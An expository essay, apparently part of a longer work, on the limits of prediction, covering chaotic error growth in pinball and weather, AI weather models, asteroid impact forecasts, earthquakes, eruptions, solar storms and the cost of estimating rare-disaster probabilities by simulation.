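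T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Reducing the starting error δ₀ tenfold adds ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon, however precise the measurements already were. If errors double every day, a tenfold reduction adds 3.3 days and a millionfold reduction adds 20. A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ₀ with better instruments, but λ is a property of the system. 1/λ is on the order of days for the weather and millions of years for the planets' orbits.

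### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces between the disks without friction, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes its surface at a point tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. The rebound doubles this angle, as a tilted mirror does with light, so the ball leaves with its direction off by at least 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, it is off by at least L × 2d/R, which is 5d. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

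An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of one could miss it completely. With fivefold growth, the horizon formula gives these limits for different starting errors:

```
error at the start      bounces until the error is 2 cm
0.1 mm                   3.3
0.001 mm                 6.2
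10⁻¹⁰ m (one atom)      11.9
10⁻¹³ m                 16.2
```

A start a thousand times more precise than the width of an atom would add only about four bounces.

Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes such a start impossible. Under this principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its momentum. But the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, so the principle alone would allow about 22 bounces. Twelve bounces is closer to an engineering limit, because the atoms in the ball and disks vibrate. This correction hardly weakens Heninger's argument, because making the start ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

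Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't improve the forecast. Heninger explains that its wave spreads at the same exponential rate as the ordinary error. Eventually the wave covers the whole table, and the calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

Heninger says a superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it would soon meet the same limit. Heninger and Johnson conclude more generally that some abilities have low ceilings and that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees, though he expects a great deal from AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists intrinsic complexity among the factors that would limit powerful AI. He expects that even such an AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting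 one another, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

An AI could far outperform humans on some tasks even if it can do little better than them on others. One reader of Heninger and Johnson imagines an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually able people could do working together at 100 times human speed. It still couldn't predict the thirtieth bounce, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

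### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

Under the horizon formula, a precise enough measurement of the starting state gives a horizon of any length. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than this. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors in the smaller motions grow faster and spread to the larger ones.

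Suppose that errors in motions half the size of the largest take five days to spoil the forecast of the largest. Suppose also that each time the sizes are halved, this step takes 63% as long. An error that starts in extremely small motions then reaches the largest ones after 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … days. The terms shrink so quickly that the sum never exceeds about 13.5 days. Each time instruments improve enough to observe motions half as large, the sum gains one more term, and after enough halvings that term adds only minutes.

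Whether the times shrink in this way depends on how quickly the wind's energy falls as the motions get smaller. The 63% figure applies if the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls as k^(−5/3). If it falls as k⁻³, every step takes equally long, the sum has no limit, and the ordinary horizon formula applies. In the atmosphere, the energy falls as k⁻³ for motions larger than about 400 km and as k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. Lorenz's argument therefore depends on how strongly errors at the small scales affect the large ones, which his simplified equations could not determine.

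### How many days better data would add

By convention, meteorologists call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation above 0.6 with the actual departures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts of large pressure patterns are useful for about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier. Forecasts gained about a day per decade while computing power grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns to computing power would produce such a trend, though new satellites and better models also contributed.

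In the same study, published in 2019, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much further forecasts could go. They used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. For each of six starting dates, they ran ten forecasts whose initial conditions differed by as much as today's measurement errors and ten whose initial conditions differed by a tenth as much. The forecasts in the first group took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather, and those in the second group took 14 or 15 days.

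Tenfold better data therefore added three to five days. The horizon formula would promise the same gain again from the next tenfold improvement, but Zhang and colleagues found that it would add only hours or perhaps minutes. Their results fit the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aε gives ordinary exponential growth, and b represents errors that spread upwards from thunderstorms and other small motions. If b were zero, an extremely small error would take an extremely long time to become large. Because b is greater than zero, the error grows even from a perfect start and reaches any given size within a fixed time.

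Smaller weather systems have shorter prediction limits. Zhang and colleagues estimate limits of less than three days for features under 200 km across, less than five days for those under 400 km and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km. So nobody could forecast an individual thunderstorm a week ahead, even with nearly perfect data.

In slides for an ECMWF workshop, George Craig separates the effect of the model from the effect of the data. On a slightly different measure, ECMWF's forecasts are useful for seven days. A perfect model with today's measurements would extend that to 8.5 days, and a perfect model with nearly perfect measurements would extend it to 13. Most of the possible improvement therefore requires better knowledge of the present atmosphere. A superintelligence could extract more of this from existing observations, but at some point it would need more instruments.

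These estimates come from comparing runs of a model, so they can be no more accurate than the model itself. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs against a single pair of runs from an American model with 3 km cells, in which errors grew at a similar rate. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the team's method and experiments, and Zhang, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) published a reply.

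Six more days of useful forecasts would be valuable. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths improved so much between 1990 and 2016 that the average error five days ahead became smaller than the error two days ahead had been. People can evacuate a coast in that time. But if the estimates are right, no forecaster could predict in January which day in June a storm will arrive.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

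AI weather models use about 40 years of reconstructed weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They match or beat physics-based models on many measures for up to ten days, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Because they learn a general rule, they need far less data than the roughly 10³⁰ years of records that an earlier estimate said forecasting from past data alone would require. That estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely matched the present, so it applies only to that method.

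AI weather models' success on ordinary forecasts doesn't show that they represent the growth of small errors correctly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the AI model Pangu-Weather several times from almost identical starting states. The differences between the forecasts grew slowly, with no sign of the rapid growth that Lorenz described. If the real atmosphere behaved like this, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

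Three years later, Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models of different designs. They reduced the differences between the starting states to as little as a thousandth of today's measurement errors. Their physics-based comparison model had a horizon of 12 to 13 days, however small the differences were. Some of the AI models had no limit. Others seemed to have one, but it came from numerical noise, and for two of these the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor. Both studies used only one starting date, 26 June 2021.

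Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one. They report that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. But in three of the four, the differences at scales of about 400 km had already reached their maximum at the first forecast step, so the experiment tested early growth at that scale only in the fourth, NeuralGCM. The study also used the same single starting date.

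Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables predicted them well, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The same kind of network, trained on every variable at every time step, reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

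Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew more as expected. This comparison is less clean because the one-hour version takes its own imperfect output as input 24 times as often.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting the errors that small motions cause. Coarse-graining can therefore bring a forecaster closer to the limit set by the atmosphere, but it doesn't remove that limit, because the small motions still affect the weather even if the model omits them.

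### Skill beyond 30 days

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather of 2020. After each forecast, they compared the result with the recorded weather, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, adjusted it slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times.

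The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used up to 32 days of recorded weather to make the adjustments. Forecasts of pressure patterns then stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days. They argue that no starting state should produce such forecasts if small errors destroyed all information about the large-scale weather within two weeks. They suggest that errors in small-scale motions may affect large-scale motions only weakly.

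This reading is doubtful mainly because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting states. Someone who films a pinball through 12 bounces can work out where it started with atomic precision, because only a very narrow range of starts leads to that path, but this doesn't help anyone predict the next ball. Vonich and Hakim define the limit of predictability as the time after which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Earlier researchers asked how long it takes for almost identical states to become unrelated, which is closer to the problem forecasters face, since they don't know the future.

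A search with hindsight can also compensate for disturbances after the start. Mathematicians have proved that in some chaotic systems, a path that receives a small random push at every step stays close to an undisturbed path from a slightly different start. From some starting state, GraphCast might therefore match the real weather for a month even if thunderstorms kept disturbing the large-scale winds unpredictably.

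Vonich and Hakim's results suggest that most of the improvement depends on hindsight. When they added the average of all their adjustments to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. The adjustments also correct faults peculiar to GraphCast. They reduced its four-day forecast error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, partly because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data.

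Some evidence suggests that the adjustments also correct real errors in the starting data. On average they strengthen the tropical circulation, which agrees with balloon measurements of stronger winds there than in the standard reconstruction of past winds. The method also worked on a second, independent reconstruction. The two-week limit is therefore still open to question at large scales, but Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody knows how to find such starting states in time for a real forecast.

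### What remains predictable

Some quantities stay predictable beyond the horizon for individual weather systems. The average of many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions has skill for up to about 23 days, because averaging removes details on which the forecasts disagree. Slowly changing variables can extend the range further. Sea surface temperature, for example, can persist for months and makes some kinds of weather more likely. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) attributes AI models' useful skill beyond about 14 days, for certain variables and regions, to this difference between fast and slow parts of the climate.

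Long-run statistics can be predictable much further ahead than a single path. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but a computer can simulate a million balls and estimate what fraction will still be between the disks.

Such forecasts work only if the statistics stay the same or change in a predictable way. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which such forecasts may fail. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably, so even a long record may be a poor guide to the future. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. A reactor at the chemical plant might settle into either a cool state with small temperature swings or a hot state with large ones. If the outcome depends on a starting difference too small to measure, the engineer may know the statistics of both states but not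 which state the reactor will settle into. Heninger and Johnson add that some regularities can survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, and that a superintelligence might find others that people have missed.

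## How far ahead can asteroids, earthquakes, eruptions and solar storms be predicted?

Asteroids and volcanoes don't react to forecasts, so natural hazards are a comparatively simple test of foresight. Even so, warning times range from about a century to nothing at all, and the reasons differ from one hazard to the next:

| Hazard | Warning today | What sets it | What better sensors or analysis could add |
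|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid with a well-measured orbit | About a century | Small measurement errors, which a close pass by a planet magnifies | Decades more for some asteroids |
| Undiscovered asteroid | None, or hours to days | Nobody has observed it | Decades, once a survey finds it |
| Change in the Earth's orbit | About 60 million years | Chaos | Almost nothing |
| Earthquake | None for the date; seconds once it has begun | Unmeasured stress in faults, unsettled physics and possibly chaos | Unknown; perhaps hours, if faults slip slowly beforehand |
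| Volcanic eruption | Usually days to months; sometimes minutes | Unseen magma and incomplete models | Earlier and more reliable alarms, above all at poorly monitored volcanoes |
| Solar flare (a burst of light and X-rays) | Only a daily probability | Poorly measured magnetic fields above sunspots | Perhaps hours |
| Solar storm (from a cloud of magnetised gas) | One to three days for its arrival; 10 to 60 minutes for its strength | The unmeasured magnetic field inside the cloud | About a day for its strength, with monitors nearer the Sun |

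### Apophis and its keyholes

The Sun's gravity dominates an asteroid's motion, and astronomers can calculate the pull of the planets very accurately. They are least certain how far along its orbit an asteroid will be on a given date. If an asteroid moves at 30 km per second and astronomers have its orbital period wrong by one second, their forecast will be off by 30 km after one orbit and 3,000 km after a hundred. Because this error grows linearly, not exponentially, impact monitoring can usually look about 100 years ahead. None of the known near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across threatens the Earth in that time, as Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues report in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023).

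For later centuries, Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues calculate the smallest distance between the asteroid's orbit and Earth's, which doesn't depend on where either body is along its orbit. If the orbits stay far enough apart, astronomers can rule out an impact even when they can't predict where the asteroid will be.

Errors grow much faster when an asteroid passes close to a planet. Apophis, about 340 metres across, will pass within 32,000 km of the Earth's surface on 13 April 2029. The Earth's gravity will change its orbit by an amount that depends on exactly how close it comes. If the pass gave Apophis an orbital period of 7/6 of a year, it would go round the Sun six times while the Earth went round seven, and the two would meet again on the same date in 2036. A keyhole is the narrow range of positions during one pass that leads to a collision at a later one. *Threat Characterization* explains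 that Apophis would graze the Earth's trailing side in 2036 if it went through one edge of the keyhole, graze the leading side if it went through the other edge, and hit the Earth if it went through anywhere in between.

In *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis* (2013), Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues calculated the widths of twenty keyholes. The keyhole for a 2036 impact was 616 metres wide. Paths 616 metres apart in 2029 would therefore be about one Earth diameter apart in 2036, so errors would grow roughly 20,000 times, about as much as in six bounces of Heninger's pinball. The widest keyhole for a 2068 impact was 2.25 metres wide, which implies that errors would grow more than five million times.

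The heat Apophis radiates also pushes it slightly, which is called the Yarkovsky effect. Sunlight warms the surface, which radiates the heat after the asteroid has turned a little, and the recoil slowly enlarges or shrinks the orbit, depending on the direction of spin. In 2013 nobody knew which way Apophis was spinning. Farnocchia and colleagues' figures imply that the effect could plausibly shift its 2029 position by about 350 km either way, whereas the uncertainty in the measured orbit was about 44 km.

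The assumptions behind the Yarkovsky calculation affected some impact probabilities far more than others. With the best estimate of Apophis's diameter, the chance of an impact in 2036 was about 7 in a billion. With an older and less certain estimate, it was 3 in a million, more than 400 times as high. The chance of an impact in 2068 was about 2 in a million and changed by only a quarter. The 2036 figure was more sensitive because its keyhole was at the far edge of the plausible positions, where a small change in the assumed spread changes the probability greatly.

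In March 2021 astronomers used radar to measure the distance to the asteroid Apophis, then 17 million km away, to within about 150 metres. According to *NASA Analysis* (2021), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, new radar and telescope data reduced the uncertainty in its 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few. None of the positions still possible would put Apophis on course to hit Earth within the next 100 years.

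Forecasts beyond that are harder, partly because the Earth's gravity will also change Apophis's spin as it passes. The change depends on the asteroid's orientation during the pass, which *The spin state of asteroid Apophis and a prediction of its change* (2026) finds that astronomers can't yet predict accurately enough. Apophis tumbles, and after the pass one of the two periods of its tumbling could be anywhere from 16 to 35 hours. The new spin will alter the Yarkovsky effect and therefore the asteroid's later path. More observations before 2029 would improve the predictions.

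An unseen collision with a smaller asteroid could also make the forecast wrong. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) calculates that a change in speed of 0.3 millimetres per second could move Apophis to a nearby keyhole, but puts the chance of such a collision below one in a million.

### Why the probability for 2024 YR4 rose before it fell

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could have severely damaged a city. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. By 29 January 2025, the European Space Agency put the probability at 1.2%. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had recorded for an asteroid that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% the day after, and then to 0.004%, according to NASA's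 *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

The probability rose because new observations narrowed the range of the asteroid's possible positions, and for a time the Earth was still within that range. Suppose the possible positions form a line 1.3 million km long, all equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The chance of an impact is then 1%. New observations then cut the line to a third of its length. There is about one chance in three that the Earth is still on the line, and if it is, the chance of an impact rises to 3%. Otherwise the chance falls to zero.

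ESA called the rise "an expected result". That is true as long as the Earth stays within the shrinking range, but nobody could have known in January that it would. In the example, the average of the two possible outcomes is still 1%. A forecaster who has good reason to expect a higher probability tomorrow, on average, should announce the higher figure today. The peak of 3.1% wasn't a mistake, because if the estimates are sound, about three in every hundred asteroids that reach that figure will hit.

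More observations ended the alarm, but astronomers had to wait for some of them. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in observations from 9 to 15 February, when the full Moon made the sky too bright. When observations resumed, only large telescopes could still see the asteroid well enough.

Better analysis can sometimes replace new observations. Micheli and colleagues report that astronomers remeasured early images of 2024 YR4 and found a faint streak in one taken two days before its discovery. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports possible but unconfirmed images of the same asteroid from 2016. In 2004, when Apophis had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, astronomers found archived images from nine months earlier and used them to rule out the impact within days. A superintelligence might search such archives much faster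 and recognise fainter objects, but it could only find asteroids that a telescope had happened to photograph.

In early 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope could still see asteroid 2024 YR4 after it had become too faint for telescopes on the ground, and by May there was still about a 4% chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032. The positions that would lead to an impact spanned about 2,600 km along the main direction of uncertainty, while the standard error of the forecast was 23,000 km. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that new observations with the telescope by de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues in February 2026 cut the error to 720 km. They now expect the asteroid to miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, and they found no possible impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

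### Asteroids that nobody has found

These long warning times apply only to known asteroids. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates that surveys have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, and 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres. By these estimates, about nine in ten asteroids in 2024 YR4's size class are still undiscovered.

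Other estimates of how many near-Earth asteroids have been found differ somewhat. NASA counts 874 over a kilometre wide and expects about 50 more, which would make that survey about 95% complete. It counts 11,373 over 140 metres and expects about 14,000 more, which would make that survey 45% complete. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) gives lower figures, about 88% for asteroids over a kilometre and 36 to 39% for those over 140 metres. Astronomers estimate most sizes from brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look like a small bright one.

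New telescopes should find many of the rest. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey in Chile will detect about 72% of those over 140 metres. NASA also plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, by 2028 to look for the asteroids' heat. JPL's *NEO Surveyor* gives a target of finding at least two-thirds of this group in five years. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), from NASA's Office of Inspector General, expects the mission to take 10 to 12 years to meet Congress's goal of 90%.

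Warning times for small asteroids may stay short. Astronomers discovered 2008 TC3, the first asteroid seen before impact, about 20 hours before it hit Sudan. De Wit and colleagues expect follow-up observations to become the bottleneck, because small asteroids fade soon after discovery. Comets from the outer solar system also come with little warning. Astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, 21 months before it passed Mars at about 140,000 km.

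### The planets' orbits

Over millions of years, chaos makes even the planets' orbits unpredictable. In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, Laskar and Gastineau (2009) simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, changing only Mercury's starting distance from the Sun, in steps of 0.38 millimetres. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one run, the disturbance spread, and the Earth could collide with another planet in a little over three billion years.

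Errors in the inner planets' positions grow roughly tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million km, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million. By the horizon formula, each tenfold improvement in measurement should add another 10 million years to the forecast. But Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011), in *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, found that the large asteroids Ceres and Vesta limit this gain. Close encounters make the asteroids' positions unpredictable after about 400,000 years, and their gravity then disturbs the planets. The exact shape of the Earth's orbit can't be forecast beyond about 60 million years, though simulations can still estimate the chance of a collision.

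### Earthquakes

Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen in a region, but they can't reliably predict the date of one. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Such an estimate is useful for building codes and insurance, but not for deciding when to evacuate.

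Earthquakes can be hard to predict even where they have recurred regularly. Parkfield, also in California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 seismologists predicted the next one for around 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. They installed instruments around the fault, but the earthquake didn't come until September 2004, and the instruments detected no clear sign beforehand.

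Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) that this kind of failure is inherent. In their view, the Earth's crust is always close to breaking somewhere, and any small earthquake may grow into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock's stress and strength throughout a large volume, which nobody can measure. A seismologist who detected the first few metres of a rupture would still not know whether it would stop there or continue for hundreds of kilometres.

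This argument explains a long record of failed predictions, but it doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. It relies on models in which small slips set off larger ones at random, and a real fault may give signs that those models leave out. Chinese officials evacuated parts of Haicheng before a large earthquake in 1975, mainly because of many small shocks. The next year, an earthquake at Tangshan came without any such warning and killed about 240,000 people. Small shocks are weak evidence by themselves, since in California only about one earthquake in 20 is followed within a week by an equal or larger one nearby.

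Bletery and Nocquet (2023) claimed in *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* to have found a more general sign of a coming earthquake. They combined 3,026 records from GPS stations near 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way it should move if the fault were already slipping where the earthquake later began, and measured how far it moved in that direction. The sum over all records rose faster and faster during the two hours before the earthquakes.

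The main criticism is that averaging doesn't remove errors that GPS stations share. Averaging 3,026 records would make independent errors about 55 times smaller, but neighbouring stations receive signals from the same satellites through much the same air, so they have some errors in common. In *Earthquake precursors? Not so fast* (2023), the geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reproduced the rise, but it disappeared when they removed the errors shared by stations in each region. Hirose, Kato and Kimura (2024) also found no such acceleration in tilt measurements before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan.

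The evidence for a two-hour precursor is therefore weak. Even if the slip is real, present instruments can't detect it before an individual earthquake, as Bletery and Nocquet acknowledge. Forecasters would also need to know how often such slips happen without an earthquake, because those slips would cause false alarms.

Machine learning has worked better in laboratories, where researchers can measure the stress on a small fault and repeat the experiment many times. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) used the sound of a slipping fault to predict the time until its next slip. In *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement*, Johnson, Wang and Johnson (2025) adapted a speech-recognition model to seismic recordings from Kīlauea, a Hawaiian volcano that had dozens of similar earthquakes as its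 summit collapsed in 2018. The model could infer how far the ground had moved at the time of the recording, but its predictions of future movement weren't robust.

For ordinary faults, forecasting has improved mostly in estimating earthquake rates. The standard statistical model, from 1988, treats every earthquake as a possible trigger for others, so it raises the forecast rate after a large shock and lowers it over time. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared this model with five neural networks on earthquake records from California, and none did better. Neural networks might still find a pattern that people have missed, but they have little data to learn from, because great earthquakes are rare and most faults have only a few decades of good recordings.

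Once an earthquake has begun, automatic systems can send a warning faster than the damaging waves travel. A warning of seconds is enough to stop a train or take cover, though people closest to the earthquake may get none.

### Volcanoes

Volcanic eruptions are easier to predict than earthquakes because rising magma usually breaks rock, lifts the ground and releases gas. At Pinatubo in the Philippines, steam explosions began on 2 April 1991 and the main eruption came on 15 June. In those ten weeks scientists set up instruments and persuaded officials to evacuate tens of thousands of people. Eruptions driven by underground steam can give much less warning because they may need no new magma near the surface. At Ontake in Japan in 2014, a tremor began only 11 minutes before an eruption that left 63 people dead or missing.

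Many periods of volcanic unrest end without a dangerous eruption. In 1976 about 70,000 people on Guadeloupe left their homes for months, but the feared eruption never came. In 1983 and 1984 the ground at Pozzuoli, near Naples, rose by well over a metre and the authorities moved about 40,000 people, but the magma didn't erupt there either.

Waiting for stronger evidence before raising an alert reduces false alarms but causes more missed eruptions. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) covers official alerts from 1990 to 2013. Only 19% of the crises that ended in an eruption had an alert level beforehand that matched the danger. More instruments would help, since many active volcanoes have few or none on the ground. Some forecasts would still be uncertain, because volcanologists can't yet calculate from surface measurements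 whether magma will stop on its way up or how much of it will erupt.

Nobody has monitored the run-up to one of the very largest eruptions, the last of which happened in New Zealand about 25,500 years ago, but crystals in the deposits provide indirect evidence. When conditions in the magma change, a quartz crystal can grow a rim with a different amount of titanium. The rim's inner boundary starts out sharp and blurs at a known rate while the crystal is hot, so its sharpness indicates how long before the eruption the rim began to form. Gualda and Sutton (2016), in *The Year Leading to a Supereruption*, used this method on a giant eruption in California about 760,000 years ago. They found that most rims had grown within a year of the eruption, probably because the pressure on the magma had begun to fall.

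These crystals can be used to date changes deep underground, but not to tell what an observer at the surface would have noticed or whether similar changes often end without an eruption. Thick, gas-rich magma can also rise quickly. *Rapid ascent of rhyolitic magma at Chaitén volcano, Chile* (Castro and Dingwell, 2009) estimates that magma in the volcano's 2008 eruption rose the last five kilometres in about four hours. Residents had felt earthquakes for about a day before the eruption. It was far smaller than the largest eruptions, so it is only a rough guide to them, but forecasters can't count on years of clear warning.

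### Solar storms

The Sun produces two main kinds of outburst, which allow very different amounts of warning. A flare's X-rays reach the Earth in eight minutes, at the same time as the light that reveals the flare, so a warning must come before the flare begins. Forecasters watch for large sunspot groups with tangled magnetic fields and issue a daily probability. They can measure these fields well at the Sun's surface but poorly higher up, where the energy builds. In August 2025 IBM and NASA released Surya, an AI model trained on solar images, which they said classified flares 16% more accurately than earlier methods and could forecast them up to two hours ahead.

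A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun that can damage satellites and power grids. A cloud travelling at 1,000 km per second takes about 42 hours to reach the Earth, though the one that caused the great storm of 1859 took less than 18. Forecasters use telescopes to see the cloud leave the Sun, then estimate when it will arrive. Riley, Mays and colleagues (2018) found in *Forecasting the Arrival Time of Coronal Mass Ejections* that these estimates were wrong by about 10 hours on average.

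The strength of the storm depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud. If it points south, it can connect with the Earth's field and let in much more energy than if it points north. Telescopes can't measure this field from a distance. Spacecraft measure it only when the cloud passes them, about 1.5 million km before it reaches the Earth. At 400 km per second that leaves about an hour of warning, and at 2,500 km per second only ten minutes.

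Measurements closer to the Sun would give much more warning time. In March 2022 the spacecraft Solar Orbiter happened to be about halfway between the Sun and the Earth, almost in line with both. In *Using Solar Orbiter as an Upstream Solar Wind Monitor for Real Time Space Weather Predictions*, Laker, Horbury and colleagues (2024) used its data to predict a storm's strength more than a day before the cloud arrived. However, a spacecraft that close to the Sun orbits faster than the Earth and soon drifts out of line. Permanent coverage would need either a fleet of spacecraft or one that could hold its position with constant thrust. Even then, the cloud might change before it reached the Earth.

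## What does it cost to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe?

A forecaster who can't predict when a disaster will happen may still be able to estimate how likely it is, which is enough to decide how high to build a sea wall. She can count past cases if the disaster is fairly common, but she usually has to simulate a rare one, and the rarer it is, the more simulations she needs.

### Counting simulated disasters

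Suppose a computer simulates a year at the chemical plant n times, with parts failing at random, and gas leaks in each run with probability p. The fraction of runs with a leak estimates p. On average np runs leak, and this number typically varies by about √(np) between batches of n runs. The relative error is therefore about √(np)/np, or 1/√(np). An accuracy of 10% requires about 100 leaks, so estimating a probability of one in a million that accurately takes about 100 million runs, and an accuracy of 1% takes about 10 billion.

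The total cost depends on how long each run takes. If one run of an epidemic model takes a minute and 10,000 processors share the work, an accuracy of 10% takes:

| Chance of the disaster in one run | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 1 week |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 19 years |

Detailed climate models are much slower. If one simulated summer took ten hours, the one-in-a-million estimate would take more than 11 years.

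More computing power helps more with estimating a probability than with a brute-force search. With a trillion times more computing, a forecaster can estimate probabilities a trillion times smaller, but a search of every setting can handle only about 40 more valves. This advantage disappears if the probability shrinks exponentially as valves are added. If exactly one of a plant's 2ⁿ settings leaks and all are equally likely, then p is 1/2ⁿ, and the same increase in computing again allows only about 40 more valves.

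### Making the disaster more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating an altered world in which the disaster is common, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose gas leaks only if all six of the plant's pumps fail in the same year, and each fails independently with probability 1/10. The true chance of a leak is one in a million. The engineer could find this by multiplying, which makes it a good test of the method:

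1. She raises each pump's chance of failure in the simulation from 1/10 to 1/2. All six then fail in about one run out of 64.
2. She gives every run with a leak a weight equal to its real probability divided by its altered probability, which is (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064.
3. She adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs.

In 6,400 runs, about 100 leak. Their weights add up to 0.0064, and dividing by 6,400 gives one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as from 100 million ordinary runs.

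The method can fail badly if the engineer overlooks another way for gas to escape. Suppose her simulation also includes a pipe that bursts in one run out of 100,000, and she hasn't made these bursts more common. The true chance of a leak is now 11 in a million. But there is a 94% chance that the pipe never bursts in her 6,400 runs, in which case she will report about one in a million with an apparent error of 10%.

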